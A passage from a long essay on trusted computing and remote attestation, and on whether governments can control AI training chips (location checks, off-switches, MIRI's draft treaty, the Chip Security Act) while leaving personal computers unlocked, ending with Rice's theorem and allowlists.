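The fullest early argument from free choice is an unsigned piece, Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003). It replied to Schoen that a service requiring approved software takes nothing away, because anyone may decline the service. Critics, it argued, assumed that the same services would exist without trusted computing and on easier terms. But better protection might make new services profitable, so the fair comparison was between a world with many services, some of them restricted, and a world with few. If the restrictions were as horrible as critics feared, a rival could win customers by offering gentler terms. The piece considered even lock-in tolerable when people knew about it beforehand, as holidaymakers know that they will have to eat in the local restaurants.

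This argument is persuasive about a film service that would never have opened without copy protection, but much less so about a service that people already use. If a bank that has accepted every browser for years begins to demand attestation, the owner of the home-made kernel loses access she had, and she can't easily replace a bank, an employer or a tax office. Schoen had made a similar reply to developers who called attestation voluntary, arguing that people who need access will be under great pressure to agree. In *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, Schoen (2003) told Intel that its policy on owner choice contained useful practices but could not prevent abuse, even if owners had to switch the technology on themselves.

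The defenders are also right that most owners cannot judge whether a program is safe, and that a managed device makes the judgement for them. Schoen counted this as a real benefit of attestation and called it "paternalist" security. The size of the benefit has to be measured, for instance by how much malware reaches Android phones from outside the official store, and the arguments of 2002 and 2003 contained no such measurements.

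Later defenders have had more experience to draw on. In *Don't fear the TPM*, a talk at the Debian Linux conference, McDowell (2025) said security chips were gaining popularity among Linux users after years in which people preferred to disable them. In *If there is anything to worry about, Secure Boot is the issue*, a comment on the Linux news site LWN, Lennie (2025) saw no problem with secure boot as long as a PC's firmware lets owners install their own keys. Lennie added that most people never check whether theirs does, and that Microsoft holds the root keys but has not caused trouble so far. This defence of secure boot on PCs fails for any device that does not let owners install their own keys.

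A contributor to the 2002 discussion *Ross's TCPA paper* also reassured owners that they could change any software they liked, and that at worst the system would no longer count as "trusted". This fully answers the worry that owners would be prohibited from changing their software. But losing trusted status is still a form of exclusion, even if the contributor didn't expect to mind it.

### Owner override

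Schoen wanted to keep the protection Safford valued but remove the power Anderson feared. The idea dates from October 2002, when people working on trusted computing asked some of their critics how to redesign it so that it mainly helped users trust their own machines. Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) carried an early sketch of Schoen's answer, the override that lets an owner who is at the machine alter its report. In his Linux Journal article *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, Schoen explained that the chip would sign a report as if its registers, which hold the start-up hashes, contained values the owner had chosen.

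Schoen left the details to a committee, but for the owner of the home-made kernel it might go like this:

1. She holds down a particular key while switching the laptop on, which a virus cannot do. IBM's machines already required this before they would wipe the chip, according to Safford, in *Take Control of TCPA*.
2. She enters the owner's password and supplies the hashes of a standard kernel.
3. The bank sends its unpredictable number, and the chip signs that number together with the hashes she supplied.
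4. The bank finds a valid signature and familiar hashes, and lets her in.

Neither a virus nor an employee without the owner's password could do the same, so banks and employers would keep most of their protection. *Fixing Trusted Computing* (2003), a post on Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten's blog Freedom to Tinker, endorsed the plan as a way to remove most of the harm while keeping most of the security.

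Unlimited Freedom argued that letting owners alter their attestation reports was absurd, like "fixing" digital certificates by allowing anyone to forge them, and that it would be simpler to leave attestation out. Whether this criticism is fair depends on whom the recipient of the report is worried about. A bank worried about criminals infecting its customers' laptops still learns something from a clean report, because altering the report requires holding down a key on the laptop, which the criminals can't do remotely. A film studio is worried about the customer, who can hold down the key whenever she likes, so it learns nothing from a clean report.

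The industry probably did not want the owner override because it would have undermined guarantees to people who distrust a computer's owner. Schoen wrote in 2003 that the companies in the Trusted Computing Group "have resisted" the idea, but he did not give their reasons. He had argued that the override would preserve every benefit Microsoft showed in its public demonstration of its scheme. If he was right, the companies were defending something they had not demonstrated, and these guarantees are the obvious candidate. Their motive need not have been sinister, since game companies that wanted to stop cheats needed the same guarantee.

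Unlimited Freedom made a better objection that has had less attention. Schoen blamed attestation for locking customers in to one company's software, but a word processor could do that by sealing its files so that no rival program could open them. Sealing happens inside the owner's machine without a report to anyone, so an override that only alters reports would not help. Schoen had conceded that sealing could make lock-in worse. His emphasis on attestation is right for a film, because the studio will not send it until it knows what the computer is running, but that reasoning doesn't apply to documents the owner writes herself. By 2005 he was describing the override more broadly, as ultimate control over which policies the chip enforces, which would cover sealing as well.

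### What became of Palladium

Microsoft unveiled Palladium in 2002 and soon renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base. It was meant to isolate protected software from everything else on the PC and encrypt data travelling from the keyboard and to the screen. IT World Canada explained that this required changes to the processor, chipset and graphics card, and that applications would then have to be rebuilt to include a component that ran in the protected space.

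Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB* reported in 2004 that Microsoft had dropped the project because its partners were unwilling to rewrite their programs. Microsoft denied this, and in eWeek's *Microsoft: Palladium Is Still Alive and Kicking* (2004) a product manager said the project was "alive and kicking". According to BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005), however, the company admitted at a 2004 conference that the concept had not been well received at first, and a year later it confirmed that it had postponed most of the plan. Longhorn, the version of Windows later sold as Vista, would include only "secure startup", which encrypts the hard drive with a key that the security chip guards. Schoen, who attended the 2005 conference for the EFF, reported that Longhorn would not support remote attestation. He still warned that later versions could build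 on secure startup, though it was harmless in itself.

The forecasts of 2002 and 2003 did unevenly:

| Forecast | Made by | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium "looks like just another vaporware" | Gerck (2002), in *TCPA / Palladium FAQ* | Right about most of the scheme |
| It will miss Longhorn, and demand is uncertain | Directions on Microsoft's *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2003) | Right |
| Trusted computing "is coming", with unstoppable momentum | Unlimited Freedom, 2003 | The chips came, without most of what Microsoft had planned for them |
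| Attestation will be among the last parts to arrive, and may never be popular | Unlimited Freedom, 2003 | Right about PCs for well over a decade |
| By 2008, switching the system off may be intolerably expensive | Anderson, 2003 | Wrong about PCs by that date |
| Some versions will make free operating systems impossible to install | Stallman, 2002 | Wrong about ordinary PCs, right about many phones and some other devices |

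Stallman was slow to accept the result. In a later note to his story, he wrote that the scheme "was implemented in 2007 as part of Windows Vista". The powers he pointed to, such as forcing upgrades and blocking particular device drivers, did give Microsoft control over its own operating system, but they did not let a remote website verify what a PC was running. By 2015 he had accepted that the chip had failed at remote verification.

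Microsoft's Palladium failed because software companies decided that rewriting their products for it was too expensive. The usual arguments for survival don't explain this failure. Nobody had to break Palladium's locks, because Microsoft never shipped most of them. Customers did not choose open machines over it in the shops, and rival countries played no part. The cost of rewriting software helps owners only for as long as it stays high.

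### Linux in 2026

Ordinary PCs still run Linux in 2026. People can buy one in any computer shop, erase Windows and install a kernel they compiled themselves. After more than twenty years of warnings that such machines would soon be illegal, this is strong evidence against that forecast. It is also evidence against the forecast that they would become scarce, because everyone else buys the same machines.

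The survival of open PCs so far is weak evidence that a ban could not work, because no government has tried one on PCs. Stallman says Senator Hollings's bill failed because the Republicans, who were less close to Hollywood, took the Senate and did not press it. If he is right, we can infer little from its failure about whether police could have enforced it.

A working Linux installation is almost no evidence that a laptop will escape exclusion, because starting a kernel involves only the laptop, while someone else decides whether to exclude it. PCs have had some protection, but only because of gaps and inconsistencies in the technology. The security developer Matthew Garrett, writing as mjg59, explained in *A short introduction to TPMs* that most chips at the time had no certificate linking their built-in key to an authority that websites recognised. Using that key directly would also have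 let sites track the owner by comparing records. PCs also vary widely. Cyberax (2025) observed in *Yes for DRM*, another comment on LWN, that nobody can work out in advance the correct hashes for an arbitrary PC. A company can do it for its own laptops because it installs them all the same way.

Both obstacles are shrinking. Stallman wrote in 2022 that the newer version of the chip does support attestation. The reader Cyberax was replying to had noted that Valorant, an online shooting game, already uses it to some extent against cheats. Attestation is easier still on phones, because one company can keep a list of every official version of the system. Stallman reported that some banking apps would not run on GrapheneOS, a modified Android, so people who were free to buy a phone and install the system they wanted still could not use those apps on it.

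## The case for controlling AI chips and leaving personal computers alone

A government has little need to ban unlocked computers to stop a program if the program depends on something scarce that the government can withhold. Many people who work on AI policy think this is true of the most capable AI systems, which developers build with tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Only a few companies can make them, so a government could control the chips and leave laptops, desktops and phones alone.

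The argument is mainly about training, in which a developer uses a huge amount of computation at once to set a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Running the finished model (inference) takes far less computation per answer.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. It concludes that rules aimed at these chips could probably leave nearly everything else untouched. AI chips have a much larger share of the world's computing power than this figure suggests, because most other chips are simple ones, such as the controllers in washing machines. But AI chips have few owners. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions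 of dollars or more, and they may train a system on over 100,000 H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI data centres.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why hardware is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to sell someone chips, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm. Regulators can also count computation in FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point), which gives them a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be.

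### Locating a chip, checking its work and switching it off

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip or its firmware that lets a regulator or supplier verify, report or limit what people do with the chip. Ansari sorts 20 proposals for governing AI hardware into monitoring, verification and enforcement, though some of them don't need a hardware-enabled mechanism. These mechanisms use much of the same technology as the laptop that the bank turned away. An H100 already has secret keys fused into it at the factory, a secure boot process and remote attestation, which cloud companies use to reassure customers who share machines.

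Monitoring tells a regulator where chips are or how busy they are. Suppose a company in Singapore buys AI chips under an export licence, and the regulator wants to know that they are still there. It could use a trusted "landmark" server in the same city:

1. The server sends a chip an unpredictable number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its built-in key and returns the signature.
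3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.
4. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. A reply that takes *t* milliseconds therefore comes from a chip at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

A reply within two milliseconds puts the chip no more than 300 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip smuggled to Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and smugglers couldn't make the reply arrive sooner. A slow reply may only mean that the network is busy, so the server would have to try many times and use the fastest result. The method also depends on the key staying inside the chip. If smugglers extracted it, a small device in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a worldwide system would need only a few dozen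 servers and cost under $1 million over several years.

Verification lets a developer prove a claim about its work to someone who distrusts the developer. In a scheme by Yonadav Shavit, firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's parameters and records its hash. The developer later gives inspectors a transcript of the training run, including the data and the snapshots. The inspectors choose a stretch of training between two snapshots, repeat the computation on a cluster that both sides trust, and check whether the result matches the second snapshot. They also examine the logs of randomly chosen chips for hashes that don't belong to any declared run. If one chip in a hundred had taken part in a secret run, a sample of 300 would include at least one such chip about 95% of the time, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about, so the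 scheme also needs a reliable register of who owns which chips.

Enforcement mechanisms go further by stopping an unlicensed chip from working. James Petrie has designed an off-switch made of thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each controlling a circuit the chip needs. Each block generates an unpredictable number, which the licensing authority signs. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its memory and, if it is valid, adds to its usage allowance, which falls as the chip works. If the allowance runs out, the block halts its circuit and the chip stops working. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that each block will need more once designers add protection against attackers who measure its power use or disturb its voltage. Researchers at RAND,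 a US think tank, describe a gentler scheme in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its normal performance.

An off-switch of this sort fully locks down a chip, and its design doesn't limit it to data centres. A manufacturer could put the same blocks in a laptop processor, so keeping the promise to leave personal computers alone depends on what laws and manufacturers require.

### How ready the mechanisms are

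Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as a product or working prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Where published sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

| Mechanism | Function | Ansari's rating | What the chip has to do |
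|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Monitoring | Currently deployable | Nothing |
| Power readings from data centres | Monitoring | Currently deployable for rough detection | Nothing |
| Location from timed replies | Monitoring | Near-term in software | Sign a number |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Monitoring | Requires R&D | Keep a count that its owner can't alter |
| Inspecting data centres | Verification | Currently deployable | Nothing |
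| Checking training transcripts | Verification | Requires R&D | Record hashes |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Verification | Speculative | Wait for signatures |
| Export controls | Enforcement | Currently deployable | Nothing |
| Off-switches | Enforcement | Requires R&D | Stop working without a licence |
| Built-in limits on links between chips | Enforcement | Speculative | Slow its own connections |

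Governments could use some of the measures in the table now. Those measures apply to companies, buildings and shipments, and none requires a change to any chip. This is good evidence that governments can do a fair amount about large-scale AI without touching home computers. These measures are less useful for a treaty between rivals. Ansari finds that the mechanisms such a treaty would need most, including FLOP counters, training transcripts and off-switches, are among the least developed.

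Controls built into AI chips would also take a long time to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to fully develop them, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Until then, older chips would keep working without the controls. Vinge's fictional regulators also had to wait for old hardware to be replaced, but data centres replace their chips sooner than most households replace a computer.

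Physical attacks are another difficulty, because the owner has the chip and can take it apart. Ansari divides attackers into companies trying to avoid fees, well-funded criminal or private groups, and states. Signed firmware could stop most of the companies. A state with a specialist laboratory could open a chip and edit its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one by one is implausible even for a state. It could do more damage by planting a flaw at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari therefore thinks governments should aim for chips that show signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than chips that nobody can tamper with.

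### Buterin's weekly signatures

The power to switch off chips is dangerous if only one government holds it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a way to share it in his January 2025 essay *d/acc: one year later*. He wanted the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two if AI became an emergency. Industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip and would keep running only if it received three signatures every week from major international bodies. The same signatures would work for every device, so the signatories could not keep one country's data centres running while shutting down another's.

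This all-or-nothing rule makes the switch much less useful as a weapon against a rival, because anyone who used it would shut down their own industry too. But if all three signatures are necessary, any one of the bodies could stop every covered data centre by refusing to sign or by losing its key. A proposal by Petrie and colleagues would let a majority of governments approve a licence, so no single government could block one, but the majority could overrule a minority.

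The closest of Ansari's categories requires several parties to sign before a training run can start, and Ansari calls it "speculative". Nobody has built a prototype, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if a signatory failed to respond. A weekly licence for the whole machine is simpler than a licence for each run, since the signatories need not know what anyone is computing, but it leaves both questions open.

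### MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe, published a draft treaty in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would begin as an agreement between the United States and China, and other countries would join later. The main limits are:

- Owners of clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing capacity of 16 H100s) must move them into monitored facilities.
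- A training run above 10²² FLOP requires a report, approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and monitoring while it runs.
- Post-training, the further training of an existing model, may not exceed 10²³ FLOP.
- No training run may exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, apart from specialised runs that the treaty's technical body authorises, for example for medicine.

Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might have a cluster of that size. The training ban is strict by recent standards, because developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025.

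The limits on clusters and on training support each other. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at best, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. A cluster of 16, the largest allowed outside a monitored facility, would therefore reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban begins.

MIRI chose the thresholds to exclude "most household and personal use", which leaves room for exceptions. It puts the H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a powerful graphics card in a gaming PC counts as a fraction of an AI chip. It would take between 48 and 160 such PCs to equal 16 H100s, which is far more than a household owns, but a large gaming café might have enough.

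The treaty relies on inspectors more than on locks inside chips. Monitored facilities must either show that their chips are not doing prohibited work or close. This fits Ansari's ratings, which list inspection as ready and most of the alternatives as not ready. It also lets owners outside the monitored facilities keep ordinary computers with no new locks in them.

The technical body could change the thresholds unless the United States or China objected, and its director could make emergency changes for up to 30 days without their approval. MIRI includes this flexibility because better algorithms and hardware reduce the resources needed to train a dangerous system. But this also implies that the limits would have to fall over time, towards the capacity of home computers.

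### Limits on faster chips

MIRI tries to slow that movement by restricting research. The treaty's technical body would review or prohibit work on faster or more efficient AI chips, on ways of making them, and on methods that greatly reduce the computation needed to train general-purpose AI.

The restriction applies to AI chips, so it would not automatically cover a faster laptop processor. New manufacturing methods are harder to separate, because fabs, the factories that make chips, use closely related processes for AI chips and for the processors in phones and PCs. A freeze on better ways to make AI chips could therefore hold back consumer chips too. If regulators let consumer chips improve anyway, gaming cards would eventually catch up with the AI chips that the treaty had frozen. An effective speed limit on AI chips would probably have to cover every chip that does large amounts of arithmetic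 in parallel, including graphics cards.

Even a general speed limit would not end general-purpose computing in any of the three senses. People could still buy an unlocked PC as fast as a locked one, and banks would have no new reason to refuse it. Buyers would lose the steady gains in speed they have had for decades. But if regulators exempted only locked chips from the limit, unlocked computers would gradually fall behind, which would amount to scarcity.

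### What the Chip Security Act would require

The United States is closer to passing a much narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to detect the smuggling of American AI chips, chiefly to China. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, originally wanted to go further. He told Reuters he would propose rules for tracking chips after sale and for preventing them from starting up without a proper export licence.

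Later versions dropped the second idea and relaxed the first. The version before the House in August 2025 required every covered chip to have a mechanism for checking its location before it could be exported (US House of Representatives, 2025). The US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered on 28 June, gives the Secretary of Commerce several ways to meet the requirement. These include the timed reply to a trusted server, periodic audits where the chips are in use, and statements from a reliable company that it still has all its chips. The Secretary could therefore carry out the law without requiring changes to any chip.

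The amendment covers certain export-controlled products "designed or marketed" for data centres. It excludes central processing units, the main processors in ordinary computers. It also has a list of things that it does not direct the Secretary to do:

- require a feature that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area);
- require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware;
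- require security mechanisms for exported chips that nobody designed or marketed for AI data centres;
- apply the rules to chips inside the United States.

As worded, the Act would not affect Americans with home computers or people abroad who buy ordinary gaming PCs. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also found that a draft of the bill excluded consumer hardware.

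Although the act does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, it does not forbid them either, and the list leaves the Secretary's powers under other export laws unchanged. The amendment also orders a review of possible improvements after two years, then annually for three more. The review must consider ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips, which goes beyond locating them, and the Secretary may then require stronger mechanisms on exports. Doctorow's prediction that failed rules lead to stronger ones could therefore come true here without another vote in Congress, although this rule had become weaker before any rule was in force.

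Classifying chips by how they were designed or marketed draws a clear line, but smugglers can ignore it. O'Gara and colleagues report that customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming cards and connected them to train AI, against the company's terms. They suggest that hardware mechanisms might help chip companies restrict each product to its intended use. That would give Nvidia a commercial motive to put controls in gaming cards, because it could then charge data centres more for their chips. Controls could spread to home computers this way without a law requiring them.

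Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill is too weak. Its audits are optional and "periodic", so an owner who expected one could move the evidence first, whereas nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. The June amendment gives the Secretary a year to impose the first requirements.

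The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. It is part of the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), whose negotiated text the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the bill would make businesses track their chips and that the House could vote that week. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on course to pass it within days. Support had grown after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China. Negotiators softened one of the bill's two other chip measures, on chipmaking machines, so the June wording of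 the Chip Security Act is useful evidence of its final terms but may not match them exactly.

### Backdoors, China and whether tracking works

Nvidia has opposed any requirement for hardware that can track or disable its chips. In August 2025, according to the hardware site 3DTested, the company said its products had no kill switches, backdoors or spyware, and called such features a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who stole the keys to an off-switch could disable data centres worldwide. Doctorow made a similar argument about security chips in PCs.

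The objection is much stronger against an off-switch than against a location check. In a location check, the chip signs a number, which gives the server no way to control the chip, although any new software may contain mistakes. The June amendment doesn't direct the Secretary to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's security, and its reviews must look for new vulnerabilities. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, since stricter controls reduce its sales. None of this refutes the warning about off-switches, which applies fully to Petrie's and Buterin's designs.

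Nvidia issued its statement a week after Chinese regulators summoned its executives to explain possible tracking functions in the H20, a chip it had permission to sell in China. Beijing has also objected to the legislation. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported its reaction in July, when the three chip measures were being added to the defence bill. Suspicion in China does little harm to a system for catching smugglers, because the smuggled chips are not supposed to be there. It matters more if buyers in other countries share that suspicion and turn to Chinese chips without American tracking. The amendment allows for this by letting the Secretary waive the rules if they unduly burden American competitiveness. A treaty would be harder, because China would have to accept the mechanisms in its own data centres. Open designs that Chinese engineers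 could inspect might help, but Ansari thinks better engineering alone cannot remove objections about sovereignty.

The chip industry has also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relates a different account, which Foster gave MIT Technology Review in November. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

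Foster sponsors the bill, so his memory of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. The engineering evidence is better. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s and says that Nvidia has called location checks in software "technically feasible to develop". It also objects that trade groups want proof at a worldwide scale before the law takes effect, which nobody can supply without deploying the system. Prototypes show that a chip can answer a timed challenge, but not how often a worldwide system would raise false alarms or how well it would resist smugglers who had time to study it. The full system can therefore fairly be called "untested", but "infeasible" is hard to defend, especially as the June amendment would also accept audits.

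### Chips and uranium

Proposals to control AI chips often borrow from the control of nuclear materials. MIRI's draft, for example, takes many of its provisions from nuclear treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps accounts of declared uranium and plutonium, inspects the sites that hold them, and uses cameras and satellite images to look for cheating. AI chips are like uranium in some useful ways: they are physical objects, few factories can make them, and large collections of them are hard to hide.

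The main weakness of comparing chips to enriched uranium is that physics fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the computation needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. A developer can also train a large model in secret and use its answers to teach a smaller one, which may stay below every threshold. Unlike uranium, a model's parameters can be copied by anyone once a developer publishes them, and no inspector can get them back. Chips also have many more ordinary uses than enriched uranium, and inspectors can't tell from power readings alone whether a data centre is training an AI or simulating the climate.

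Uranium also has to be in one place to be useful in a bomb, while computation can be spread out. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across different continents over ordinary internet links. RAND researchers calculated that the developers of BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, could in theory have hidden its training as 58 separate jobs of 10²² FLOP each, none of which would exceed MIRI's threshold for monitoring. The sceptic Milton Mueller concludes that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

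Mueller's conclusion is too strong for the largest models, at least for now. Training over the internet is still far behind what developers do in data centres, and it may not catch up. MIRI would also prohibit or control research into distributed training, but such a treaty would extend from hardware to ideas, which are much harder to count. Off-switches would also go beyond the nuclear precedent, because the IAEA works with the consent of its member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

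The case for leaving personal computers alone depends on dangerous AI continuing to need a lot of hardware. If small models became dangerous, regulators could lower their thresholds to include the machines that run those models. Ansari cites Puri's warning that naively adjusting the thresholds to stop attacks with miniature AI systems would disrupt a lot of harmless work in universities and businesses.

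## Can a chip refuse one kind of program?

An off-switch stops every program on a chip, and a cap on cluster size applies whatever the cluster is computing. If dangerous AI could ever run on a home computer, regulators would want a chip that refused that kind of program and ran all the others. Doctorow's central premise is that nobody knows how to build such a chip. He offered no proof, but mathematicians had proved a closely related result almost sixty years earlier.

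### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem rules out any procedure that can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, wrote that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". A class is nontrivial if some programs belong to it and others don't, and completely recursive if a procedure can always correctly decide whether a program belongs. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to how its code is written. A procedure can check whether any program's code contains the word "film", but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever save a film.

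The proof builds on Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could use it to write a program D that reads another program's code, checks whether that program would stop when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, D would stop exactly when it didn't stop, which is a contradiction.

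Now suppose a film studio had a perfect checker that could tell whether any program would ever save an unlocked film. The studio could use it to do what Turing proved impossible:

1. Take any program P, and run it in a way that prevents it from saving anything.
2. Write a new program Q that runs P and then, if P stops, saves an unlocked film.
3. Give Q to the checker. If P stops, Q saves the film. If P runs for ever, Q never gets that far.
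4. The checker's answer about Q therefore reveals whether P stops. No procedure can do that for every P, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

The same steps work for a checker that looks for gun parts, currency mining or AI. The textbook *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2025) shows them in a single line of code, with a variable whose value changes only if another program stops.

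Møller and Schwartzbach show that the problem remains even if every program is certain to stop, because a program can have infinitely many inputs and nobody can try them all. Even very short programs can be hard to judge. One of their examples reads three whole numbers, adds their cubes and outputs "true" if the total is 42. Whether it could ever output "true" was an open question from 1954 until 2019, when mathematicians found three suitable numbers after more than a million hours of computing.

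### What the theorem leaves open

A lock can avoid the theorem by using an allowlist, which lets a device run approved programs and refuse everything else without judging their behaviour. The device only has to compare a hash or check a signature, which takes a fraction of a second and always produces an answer. People judge the programs beforehand by testing them, reading their code or trusting their developers. They may make mistakes, but the theorem doesn't prevent the device from enforcing the list. However, the device also refuses every harmless program that nobody has submitted for approval, such as a home-made kernel that keeps an old printer working.

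A detector looks for signs of the unwanted program and lets everything else run. It can work if it is allowed to make mistakes or answer "maybe". Møller and Schwartzbach point out that a checker that always answers "maybe" is never wrong, so the engineer's task is to make it give a definite answer as often as possible. The device's maker must then decide what happens to the doubtful programs. Refusing them keeps out every forbidden program but blocks some harmless ones, while running them allows every harmless program but may let some forbidden ones through. Linux refuses to load small user-supplied programs into its kernel unless its checker can show that they are safe, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite a good program until it passes.

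Real computers also have limited memory, while the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A machine with *n* bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so watching it for 2ⁿ steps would show whether its program stops. This is impractical because even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, while the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

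A chip does not need to predict what a program will do if it can detect and stop a forbidden act when the program attempts it. Processors already stop a program that tries to read another program's memory. This works when the forbidden act is a distinct event, but training an AI or designing a dangerous organism is a long series of additions and multiplications, none of which is suspicious by itself.

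A maker can therefore lock down a computer, but cannot make the lock refuse every forbidden program and still allow every harmless one. Doctorow's premise is correct if the lock has to do both. It gives no reason to think that a maker willing to accept mistakes will fail, and those mistakes may do the maker very little harm if other people suffer from them.

### Approved programs that run other programs

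An allowlist becomes much weaker when one of the approved programs can run others. An interpreter for the programming language Python reads a text file of instructions and carries them out. The device checks the interpreter's signature, but it treats the text file as data, like a letter opened in a word processor. Browsers likewise run the JavaScript code in web pages, and spreadsheet programs run formulas. In 2020 Microsoft announced LAMBDA, an Excel function that lets users express any computation as a formula.

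An interpreter is universal in Turing's sense, so a single approved one can eventually carry out any computation that an unapproved program could.

Interpreted programs still have two handicaps. First, they can run tens of times more slowly than ordinary programs, although browsers have reduced this by translating JavaScript into machine instructions as it runs. Web pages have been able to draw with the graphics chip since 2011, and in 2023 Chrome began to let them use it for general calculation. People have run small language models inside a page. Second, an interpreter can limit what its programs access. A web page can calculate anything, but it can't open the owner's files unless the owner chooses them. An allowlist that includes a browser can therefore still protect a film's decryption key, but it can't prevent a calculation that needs only numbers.

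Whoever manages the list can close this gap by approving each script separately or by leaving interpreters out. Microsoft publishes a list of its own programs that it advises companies to block because attackers could use them to run unapproved code. These restrictions would barely affect a shop till. On a home computer, they would require removing the browser or limiting it to approved websites, which most people would notice much sooner than the loss of an unapproved kernel.

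### Banknotes in copiers and image software

Colour copiers, which have refused to copy banknotes for decades, are probably the best example of programmable equipment that refuses one job and does the rest. In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, worked out that one copier detected a pattern of five rings, each about a millimetre across, that many central banks print repeatedly on their notes. Kuhn called it the EURion constellation. The distances between the rings keep the same proportions when someone turns the note, so a machine can search for the pattern without recognising the note itself.

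Image software uses another method. A group of central banks developed a detection module and supplied it to software companies without publishing how it worked. Adobe built it into Photoshop in 2003. Tests by Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, indicated that the module detected something other than the rings, probably a hidden watermark.

Banknote detection works well because the people who want it also design the notes. They can add a mark that hardly ever appears by accident, and there are only a few hundred designs to cover. The detector also examines pictures rather than programs, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. It can still block lawful copying, because it recognises a note but not the reason for copying it. American law allows colour pictures of banknotes that are one-sided and much larger or smaller than the original, yet designers complained that Photoshop refused images they could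 lawfully use.

Owners who object can use GIMP, a free image editor without the module. The US Secret Service reported that almost 60% of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States in 2013 came from inkjet or laser printers, up from less than 1% in 1995. So plenty of forgers still had working equipment after a very accurate detector had been in wide use for a decade. The rise doesn't show that detection failed, because printers had become far better and cheaper since 1995, and detection may have prevented many casual forgeries.

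### Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining

In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum bought so many graphics cards that gamers couldn't find any. Nvidia announced that its new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Nvidia was also launching a separate range of cards for miners.

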